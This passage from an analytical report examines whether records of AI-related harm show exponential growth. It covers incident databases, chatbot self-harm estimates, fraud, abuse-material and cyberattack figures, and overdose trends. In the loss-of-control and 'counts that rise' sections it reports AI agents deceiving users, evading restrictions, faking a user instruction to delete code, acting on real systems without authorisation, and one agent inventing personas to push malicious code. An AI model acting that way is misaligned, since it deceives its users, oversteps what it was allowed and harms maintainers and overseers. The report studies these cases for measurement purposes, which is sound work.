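Small improvements in reporting can also combine to raise the incident count a lot. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it. The database must then collect the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, 1.6 percent of harms enter the database. If 60 percent pass each filter, 4.7 percent do, so the count triples without any change in harm.

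Underreporting does not distort the trend as long as the share of harms that people report stays constant. If people always recorded 1 percent of harms, reports would grow at the same rate as harm. But that share has probably changed a good deal since 2022. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, but he did not say how much.

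Some harms also get more scrutiny than others. In a roundup of incidents from June and July 2025, the AI Incident Database (2025) noted that antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok received sustained coverage, while disinformation in conflict regions received limited attention, though it considered the cumulative effect of that disinformation substantial. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to miss slow and diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press. If such harms were doubling every year, the records might hardly show it.

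### Separating use from danger

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling whether AI is becoming more harmful or people are just using it more. The analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, the question was how many conversations per calendar year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

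The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two consecutive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash records.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence to place in the result. The directions of the two trends then place the harm in one of four trajectories:

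| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm is unclassifiable if either trend is too small or too uncertain. Total harm must be rising on an escalating trajectory and falling on a receding one. On the other two trajectories it can rise or fall, so a harm classified as "mitigating" may still have more victims every year.

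### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source records how often chatbots respond badly to users at risk of suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to their estimates of weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

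They also used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate how often chatbots gave harmful replies. The share was about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October onwards. Together, these figures give the following yearly totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 | +1.10 |
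| Share with harmful replies | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 | +0.51 |

Harm per exposure fell by 44 percent, but exposure tripled, so total harm rose by two thirds. This is a mitigating trajectory.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed, with 95 percent confidence, that each harm estimate was within a factor of 2 of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges and classified each result. After an adjustment for uncertainty about the direction of the trends, the weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating. Under the assumed errors, the 95 percent interval for the change in harm per exposure runs from a fall of about 80 percent to a rise of about 70 percent. An improvement is likely, but the data do not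 rule out that chatbots became more dangerous.

The yearly totals also hide a sharp turn within 2025. The same inputs give these approximate weekly figures, with the number of users in July interpolated:

| | US users per week | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Share with harmful replies | Conversations with harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
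| July 2025 | 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 144,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these estimates, harm rose almost fivefold in 18 months, then fell by 80 percent in the next five months. By December 2025 it was slightly below its January 2024 level, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. Comparing 2024 with 2025 shows only that harm rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period.

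Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved when OpenAI's did, and the size of the fall depends on that assumption. The estimated levels are probably too high, because OpenAI's percentages come from tests on especially difficult conversations. The number of harmful replies also doesn't measure how much injury they cause, because most people who receive one may come to no harm, while a few may die.

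Anyone who had relied on the incident databases would have reached very different conclusions about the same harm:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms described in those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| Individual OECD cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
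| Estimated conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

The jump from 2 to at least 10,014 comes from composite reports, which describe a general pattern rather than a single event. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Another assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. OpenAI's statement only reported conversations that users were already having, but its publication in 2025 made that year look thousands of times worse than 2024. Three more of the twelve AIID incidents were safety tests in which researchers deliberately provoked the harmful replies.

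Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite reports from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025, which left three cases. Such numbers are too small to support a growth rate, because one more news story would have changed a threefold increase into a fourfold one.

The method gives firmer results when the law requires companies to report. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles even though the number of crashes almost doubled. They gave a mitigating trajectory a weight of 91 percent. They declined to classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams, where attackers don't report how often they try.

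### The month when loss-of-control reports doubled

The Observatory recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July. That increase is too large to be random scatter, which would be about 13 cases in June and 17 in July if the events were independent. If cases kept rising by 94 percent a month, there would be about 850,000 in July 2027.

Growth is much slower when measured over a longer period. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August publication, gives the earlier peak as 10.5 cases a day in March. The rate in the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3 a day, 8 percent higher. The doubling time is between three and four years when measured from peak to peak, compared with about one month when measured from June to July.

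June was also unusually quiet. The Observatory had recorded 1,664 cases by 9 August, or about 7.5 a day since the start of the year, but only 5.3 a day in June. Part of July's increase was therefore a return to normal. With less than a year of data and a dip in the middle, the series is not enough to tell whether cases are growing exponentially, linearly or along an S-curve.

The reasons for the July rise are also unclear. The Observatory says its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools (exposure) and how willing they are to discuss problems openly (reporting propensity), according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Most of the year's cases came from software developers using AI at work, as Eastern Eye (2026) reports, so the count could double if developers gave agents twice as many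 tasks. To tell whether agents had become less obedient, the Observatory would need to know how many tasks developers gave them in June and July.

Public attention also increased at about that time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) describes several incidents that had become public in the previous few weeks, in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real systems without authorisation. A developer who had read about them might watch an agent more closely and would have more reason to post about minor disobedience.

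The Observatory's data still show that AI systems deceive users and evade restrictions in ordinary work as well as in safety tests. In one case, an agent imitated its user's writing style to fake an instruction to delete a directory of source code. The true number of cases is probably higher than the count, because a case is counted only if a user notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it on one particular social network.

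According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Observatory's researchers also found that a growing proportion of cases involved more severe deception. This is better evidence than the total that AI behaviour has changed, because a general increase in posting would raise reports of mild and severe cases alike. It is not conclusive, since people may have become especially keen to share dramatic cases. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, so even a perfect count would measure how often AI systems misbehave, not how much harm they do.

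The OECD's monitor then added the Observatory's report of rising incident counts to its own count of incidents. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarises news coverage of the Observatory's findings, including the July figure.

### Counts that rise when someone searches

In autumn 2026 AI companies reviewed their earlier tests and internal use, and found many episodes in which their models had acted without permission. The episodes had taken place over months but became public at nearly the same time. A graph of them by publication date would show a surge of misbehaviour in the autumn, even if the models had misbehaved at a constant rate all year.

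Such discoveries can be uneven. A review by the UK AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions by AI models, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and invented online personas to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm. A database could gain 19 incidents from this review while total harm stayed the same.

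Plotting each episode by the date it happened would remove the false surge, but recent months would then look too safe because nobody has reviewed them yet. A curve fitted to such data might show growth levelling off when it is not. The AIID has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its editors keep adding incidents from earlier years.

Searching for past incidents helps companies find problems to fix, but the resulting count can show whether incidents are rising only if the amount of searching stays the same. A company could compare months fairly by reviewing a random sample of the same size from its agents' activity each month, but one large review after a scandal cannot show whether the problem is growing.

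### A forecast that assumes exponential growth

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon used the AIID to predict that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team described this as "rapid, compounding growth", but its formula could hardly have produced any other pattern.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In its simplest form, the expected number of incidents in year t is:

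ln(expected incidents) = a + bt

Each additional year multiplies the expected number by e^b. The team allowed the slope to change in 2021, when incidents began to rise faster, and added some flexibility for past years. The forecast itself grows by an almost constant percentage:

| Year | Median forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 | |
| 2026 | 438 | 45% |
| 2027 | 628 | 43% |
| 2028 | 907 | 44% |
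| 2029 | 1,318 | 45% |
| 2030 | 1,902 | 44% |

The forecast is exponential because the team modelled the logarithm of the expected count as a straight line. The Poisson part of the model describes only the random scatter around that count, so the team could have kept it and let the expected count rise linearly or towards a ceiling, then compared the forecasts. The team also smoothed the results so that forecast incidents could not fall. It acknowledged that its model assumes endless growth, and that incidents would probably level off once AI reached full adoption.

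The headline range, a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030, is also wider than the forecast justifies. It compares the team's 90 percent interval for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, with the 2024 total of 215. Measured from the team's own forecast of 302 incidents for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

To check the method, the team predicted each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data:

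| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that scaled the average of the past three years by recent growth. But the simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage came entirely from 2024. The team also adjusted the width of its prediction intervals until all three years fell inside them, so those years can't independently test the intervals. All of these forecasts were for one year ahead, while the headline forecast was for five years ahead.

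The forecasts have had mixed results. In mid-2026 the AIID was adding new incidents at a rate of nearly 590 a year, well above the forecast of 438, though it was also adding older events. The forecasts for individual categories were less accurate. The model predicted that misinformation incidents would rise by 60 percent in 2025, and incidents of discrimination and toxic content by 42 percent. According to Booth's article, misinformation and discrimination incidents both fell, although late additions could still change those figures.

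Even a perfect forecast of the total would only predict what the AIID will contain. The team acknowledged this and noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply while harm was rising.

### Why two periods cannot show the shape of growth

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, which is enough to show whether harm rose or fell. It can't show whether growth is exponential, because every type of curve can pass through two points. Their yearly estimates for chatbots, 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, fit all of these:

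| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling of 5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 2025 | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| 2026 | 5.6 million | 6.7 million | 4.7 million |
| 2027 | 7.2 million | 11.1 million | 4.9 million |
| 2028 | 8.8 million | 18.5 million | 5.0 million |

On an escalating trajectory, exposure and harm per exposure are both rising. Total harm still may not be growing exponentially, because both could be rising by a smaller percentage every year.

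A third year's count lets us compare two growth rates, but random scatter can easily hide the difference between them. The AIID's count grew by 52 percent from 2022 to 2023 and by 44 percent from 2023 to 2024. Adding another 51 incidents would have brought the 2024 count to 200, and growing by another 52 percent would have brought it to 227. The actual count was 215, about halfway between. Scatter in counts of this size typically changes the difference between the two growth rates by about 30 percentage points, so a fall of 8 points is very weak evidence that growth slowed.

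The choice of data matters just as much. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 instead of 215. With that figure, the annual growth rate would have risen from 52 to 56 percent, and growth over the same three years would look slightly faster than exponential.

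## What do records of fraud, abuse images and cyberattacks show?

Incident databases depend on news coverage, but police, child-protection organisations and security companies keep their own records. These cover far more cases and, for fraud, measure harm in dollars. US records of online fraud go back far enough to compare growth over several years. Records of AI-related abuse material and cyberattacks cover a shorter period, and a change in who reports can distort them badly.

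### Fraud losses since 2020

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives the total losses that people reported each year:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
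| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fivefold in five years, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes the trend as "compounding at an alarming rate". But the growth rate has been much lower since 2022 than before. Over all six years, a straight line fits the totals slightly better than an exponential does, whether errors are measured in dollars or percentages. From 2022 onwards, an exponential that grows by 27 percent a year fits better, but those four totals are too few to rule out linear growth.

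Generative AI cannot explain the fastest growth in fraud losses. Yearly losses had already more than doubled in two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth then slowed, though it should have sped up if AI had put fraud on a steeper path. AI may still have added to losses, because growth might have slowed even more without it.

Complaints rose by 27 percent between 2020 and 2025, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. Most of the growth in total losses therefore came from larger losses per complaint rather than more complaints. In 2024, complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000 while losses rose by a third, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). Only about 256,000 of that year's complaints involved a loss, so the average loss among them was about $65,000.

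The main distortion is that most victims never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a non-profit that handles consumer complaints). If that share rose to 6 percent, recorded losses would rise by a quarter, about as much as they did in 2025, without any additional fraud. Better reporting is less likely to explain the rise in 2024, when the number of complaints fell, although victims of large frauds may have become more willing to come forward.

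### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

Most of these losses have no recorded connection to AI. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. They made up 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

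We can't calculate a growth rate from one year's figure, and the figure itself is very uncertain. It counts complaints that mention AI, so it misses victims who never realised that a voice or video was fake. The FBI has acknowledged that the figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

Recorded losses from AI-related investment fraud depend heavily on how it is defined. People lost $8.65 billion to investment fraud in 2025, and complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of that, or 7 percent. Mengesha and colleagues note that the FBI also associates one type of cryptocurrency scam with AI-generated media. That type accounts for $7.28 billion, or 84 percent. The true share probably lies between the two, but switching from the narrow definition to the broad one would raise the recorded losses more than elevenfold. The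 count could also jump in its second year simply because more victims have learned to recognise AI.

### Checking Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

A widely quoted forecast from the consultancy Deloitte shows why the definition matters. The trade news site Biometric Update reports it as a prediction that generative AI could enable US fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, growing 32 percent a year. The starting figure is almost as large as all the online-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2023. In an interview published by Equipment Finance News, Deloitte principal Satish Lalchand also applied the 32 percent growth rate to US fraud losses as a whole.

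| Year | Deloitte's forecast at 32% a year | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion | |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

Deloitte's forecast has so far been within 3 percent of all reported losses, and its conservative scenario, about $22 billion in 2027, already looks too low. But if the forecast is read as covering only fraud that AI makes possible, its $21.4 billion for 2025 is 24 times the FBI's count. The FBI's count is surely too low, but Deloitte's figure would require nearly all reported online crime to have involved AI since at least 2023.

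Even total losses may not reach $40 billion in 2027. To do so, they would have to grow by 38 percent a year for two years, faster than in any year since 2022. At the 2025 growth rate, they would reach about $33 billion.

Email fraud is a more direct test. Deloitte considered it a type of fraud that generative AI could especially increase, because the technology lets criminals target many victims at once with the same resources. Businesses and individuals lost about $2.7 billion to email fraud in 2022, and Deloitte estimated that AI-enabled email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in an "aggressive" adoption scenario. The FBI puts losses from business email fraud at $3 billion in 2025. Losses therefore grew by less than 4 percent a year, and they would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach Deloitte's figure.

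### Deepfake scams and cloned voices

Losses alone do not show whether AI makes each scam more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer this question for investment scams that use deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos, images or voices that imitate real people. The AI Incident Database contained 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but the estimated number of people harmed in the 2025 incidents ranged from 23 to 970,166. The trend was clearer in the FBI's figures for all investment fraud, where complaints rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 and losses rose by about a third.

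The researchers had no count of attempted scams to compare with these losses. Cybersecurity organisations have reported that deepfake detections quadrupled worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and that attempts at deepfake fraud in contact centres rose 14-fold the following year. If attempts on US investors rose at a similar rate, the average attempt now does much less damage. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that exposure was rising faster than harm, but they judged that the trend could not be classified because the available figures came from other settings.

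Voice-clone fraud, in which a scammer might imitate a relative on the phone, presents a similar problem. The researchers could classify its trend only by measuring exposure as the whole population at risk, which they call "a rather weak denominator". That population barely changes from year to year, so dividing harm by it gives almost the same trend as total harm and cannot show whether scam calls are becoming more convincing or just more common. Even a crude count of the people scammers targeted would be more useful.

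### Abuse reports and one company's training data

Reports of child sexual abuse material linked to generative AI have grown much faster than fraud losses. In the United States, companies and the public send such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. NCMEC began tracking which reports were linked to generative AI in January 2023, and says that 1.1 million of the reports it received in 2025 came from Amazon's AI division.

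| Year | All reports linked to generative AI | Growth | Reports without Amazon's 1.1 million | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | | 4,700 | |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 14-fold | 67,000 | 14-fold |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 22-fold | about 400,000 | 6-fold |

Growth appears to be speeding up if Amazon's reports are included, which would make it superexponential, but without them it is slowing down, though still very fast. Because NCMEC rounds its totals, the number of 2025 reports from sources other than Amazon could be anywhere from 300,000 to 500,000, which is 4.5 to 7.5 times the 2024 total. This range is right only if few of the 2024 reports came from similar scanning by Amazon.

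NCMEC explains that Amazon's reports concerned material in the datasets it used to train AI models. According to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), software compared the files with a database of known abuse images and reported every match. All 380,000 reports that Amazon filed in early 2025 concerned known images of real victims, not AI-generated ones. Amazon told reporters that it takes a "deliberately cautious approach" to scanning, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). That caution helps keep abuse material out of AI models, but it also produced 1.1 million reports that NCMEC says contained no actionable information.

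The misunderstanding lasted for months. The New York Times gave a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, and Techdirt, a technology news site, later pointed out that nearly 80 percent of them involved no AI-generated abuse material. Subtracting Amazon's 380,000 leaves about 105,000 reports from everyone else in that half-year. If everyone else sent about 400,000 over the full year, roughly 300,000 of those came in the second half, so reports from sources other than Amazon were still rising quickly late in 2025.

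Most of the remaining reports do not describe a newly generated image either. NCMEC counted more than 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material, the harm most people would assume the total measures. It counted at least 30,000 more of users who tried to generate such material, and over 12,000 about material that other companies had found in training data. The total also includes chats and other activity involving generative AI. The 7,000 reports are less than half a percent of the 1.5 million headline total, and a single year's count cannot show how fast such reports are growing.

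OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024, according to MediaPost, a marketing news site. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later, so growth in use can explain only a small part of the increase. The rest could come from better detection, more attempts at misuse per user, or new features that make misuse possible.

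It is clearer that misuse rose than by how much. Reports from companies other than Amazon rose several-fold in a year, and if misuse had actually fallen, only an extreme change in reporting could explain that rise. But reports also miss images that people make with software on their own computers and share privately. For harms that are very common or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems and online platforms.

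### Hacking skill and recorded attacks

Researchers have measured both AI's capability at cyberattacks and the harm from them, so the two can be compared directly. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at a success rate of 80 percent, instead of METR's usual 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on these tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With any single model left out, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months.

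Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or a new rate of progress, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

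An independent estimate is similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Recorded attacks have increased much more slowly. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of security incidents and data breaches reported by investigators, insurers and police forces around the world. Mengesha and colleagues compare its reports for the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025. Three of the rows below come from those reports.

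| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| AISI's cyber time horizon, late 2024 to February 2026 | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research's cyber time horizon, since 2024 | 4.3-fold |
| Confirmed data breaches (12,195 to over 22,000) | 1.8-fold |
| Security incidents (22,052 to over 31,000) | 1.4-fold |
| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance (927 to 1,300) | 1.4-fold |
| All online-crime losses reported to the FBI, 2024 to 2025 | 1.3-fold |

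Harm grew in all of these records, but far more slowly than AI models' hacking skill. If harm had been proportional to the time horizon, attacks and losses would have increased at least fourfold. The comparison has two weaknesses. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, so part of the rise in breaches may come from new contributors. The figures also cover only a period when AI mostly helped with parts of an attack. They end in 2025, before the release of the models that could complete whole attacks on simulated company networks.

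Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether attacks on large financial companies were becoming more dangerous. Verizon recorded 117 breaches at such companies in the first year and 50 in the second, while breaches across the whole sector rose by 40 percent. The fall at large companies probably reflects the change in contributors to the data. In both years, nearly all the recorded incidents at these companies were breaches, most likely because companies handle failed attacks internally and never report them. Without a count of failed attacks, nobody can calculate how often attacks succeed.

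Mengesha and colleagues also could not separate AI's contribution. Verizon's 2026 report used data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups who had misused its models, half of whom had sought help with about 15 or more hacking techniques. Verizon concluded that AI mainly automated and scaled up familiar methods. Mengesha and colleagues therefore assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on financial companies now involve some AI, so they could not compare attacks with and without it.

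Capability has advanced further since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could make them do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That is a judgement about future risk, and the harm records for 2026 will show how much damage has already resulted.

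### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One episode from 2026 shows how an alarming rise in attacks can produce few confirmed victims. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, contained two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed the flaws in 2024 but believed nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks and warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation helped large web hosts fix their servers before it published the patches on 21 October.

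*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to use the flaws from 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Some attackers had either obtained the details in secret or found the flaws themselves. Many defenders therefore had no time between disclosure and attack, although one case cannot show whether the usual delay is shrinking.

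The number of attempts then rose far faster than the number of known successes:

| Date | Attempts | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempts recorded | None |
| 22 October | Millions, by the internet company Cloudflare's count | None, according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials |
| 26 October | Over 50,000 on one laboratory's monitoring systems, with a peak of 5,100 an hour | 35, all on another researcher's decoy servers |
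| 28 October | | 25 real servers |

The figures for 22 October come from *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of experts said most of the public attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack, and Palo Alto Networks later withdrew its claim that the flaws had caused a break-in at a European government agency.

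SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives the figures for 26 October. The 35 successes and 50,000 attempts come from different systems, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate. The 35 successes were against decoys that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. At that point nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation.

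On 25 October, attackers had already used the flaws, together with a Linux bug, to take control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported the attack three days later. The attackers had found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, learned the software version of about 5,000 of them, and narrowed these down to 240 targets. They appear to have used AI throughout. Investigators found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with a hacking tool that used Chinese AI models.

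By 30 October Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, with some luck. The early, secret distribution of patches had worked, and the flaws were difficult to exploit. But many servers remained unpatched, and SC Media UK reported that another security firm had privately built an attack that worked on standard server settings. On 3 December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction, which suggests that the feared wave had not come.

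Attempted attacks rose from a handful to millions within five days, while the number of known victims rose from zero to a few dozen servers at most over a slightly longer period. Using attempts to measure harm would therefore have exaggerated its known growth. AI also helped defenders in this case, because Calif's work led to the patches. A flaw that was easier to exploit, or that attackers found first, could have caused far more harm.

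### How strongly the records support each shape

The judgements below concern the shape of growth in harm so far.

| Harm | Growth in the records | Main distortion | Shape best supported | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 64% in 2021, 21% to 33% a year since 2023 | Most victims never complain, and most recorded losses have no known link to AI | Exponential at about 27% a year since 2022, with linear growth still possible; no trend yet for AI-related fraud | Moderate for all fraud, none for AI-related fraud |
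| AI-related child sexual abuse material | 14-fold in 2024, about 6-fold in 2025 without Amazon | Companies' scanning and reporting changed | Fast growth at a falling percentage rate | Low for the shape, moderate for the rise |
| Cyberattacks | 1.4-fold for incidents and 1.8-fold for breaches in one year | Verizon's contributors changed, and failed attacks go unreported | None, because two years cannot show a shape | Low for the size of the rise; higher that harm grew more slowly than AI's hacking skill through 2025 |

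## What made other fast-growing harms level off?

Records of AI-related harm cover too few years to show how long fast growth lasts, but records of some older harms go back decades. In the United States, drug overdose deaths grew exponentially for almost 40 years, while road deaths stopped rising in the 1970s even though people kept driving more.

### Overdose deaths in the United States

Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues (2018), in *Changing dynamics of the drug overdose epidemic in the United States*, examined 599,255 accidental overdose deaths between 1979 and 2016. An exponential fitted the yearly death rate almost perfectly:

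deaths per 100,000 people = 10^(−0.038 + 0.032 × (year − 1978))

This rate doubles about every nine years, but no single drug followed such a curve. Cocaine was a leading cause of overdose deaths in 2005 and 2006, then prescription opioids, heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl overtook it in turn. The total resembled the staggered waves described earlier, but Jalal and colleagues could not explain why such different epidemics combined into a smooth exponential. They suggested that the exponential growth might continue for several more years.

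Four years earlier, *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic* (Darakjy, Brady and colleagues, 2014) had predicted the opposite. Farr's Law, which dates from the 19th century, holds that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetric curve. The table compares both forecasts with the actual death rates per 100,000 people.

| Year | Exponential forecast | Farr's Law forecast | Actual |
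|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23.4 | 13.4 | 32.3 |
| 2023 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 31.1 |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 11.4 | 23.7 |
| Year to April 2026 | about 30 | about 10 | 19.5 |

The exponential curve underestimated the US overdose death rate during the pandemic and now overestimates it. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) report in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that the 2024 rate fell below the curve's 95 percent range for the first time since 2001. The actual rates in the table include suicides, which the curve leaves out, so the rate of accidental deaths is even further below it.

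The Farr's Law forecast was wrong from the start because of its method. Darakjy and colleagues divided each year's growth factor by the previous year's, averaged the results over 2007 to 2011, and got 0.9876. They assumed that the growth factor would keep shrinking by that ratio every year, which guarantees an eventual peak. But growth was speeding up at the end of their data, from 1.5 percent in 2009 to 3.6 percent in 2010 and 7.9 percent in 2011. The average was still below 1 because growth had slowed sharply in 2007 and 2008.

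US overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and had fallen 40 percent, to 66,937, by the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). The decline has slowed. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found that deaths fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026 but were still rising in 430 counties.

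### Why overdose deaths fell

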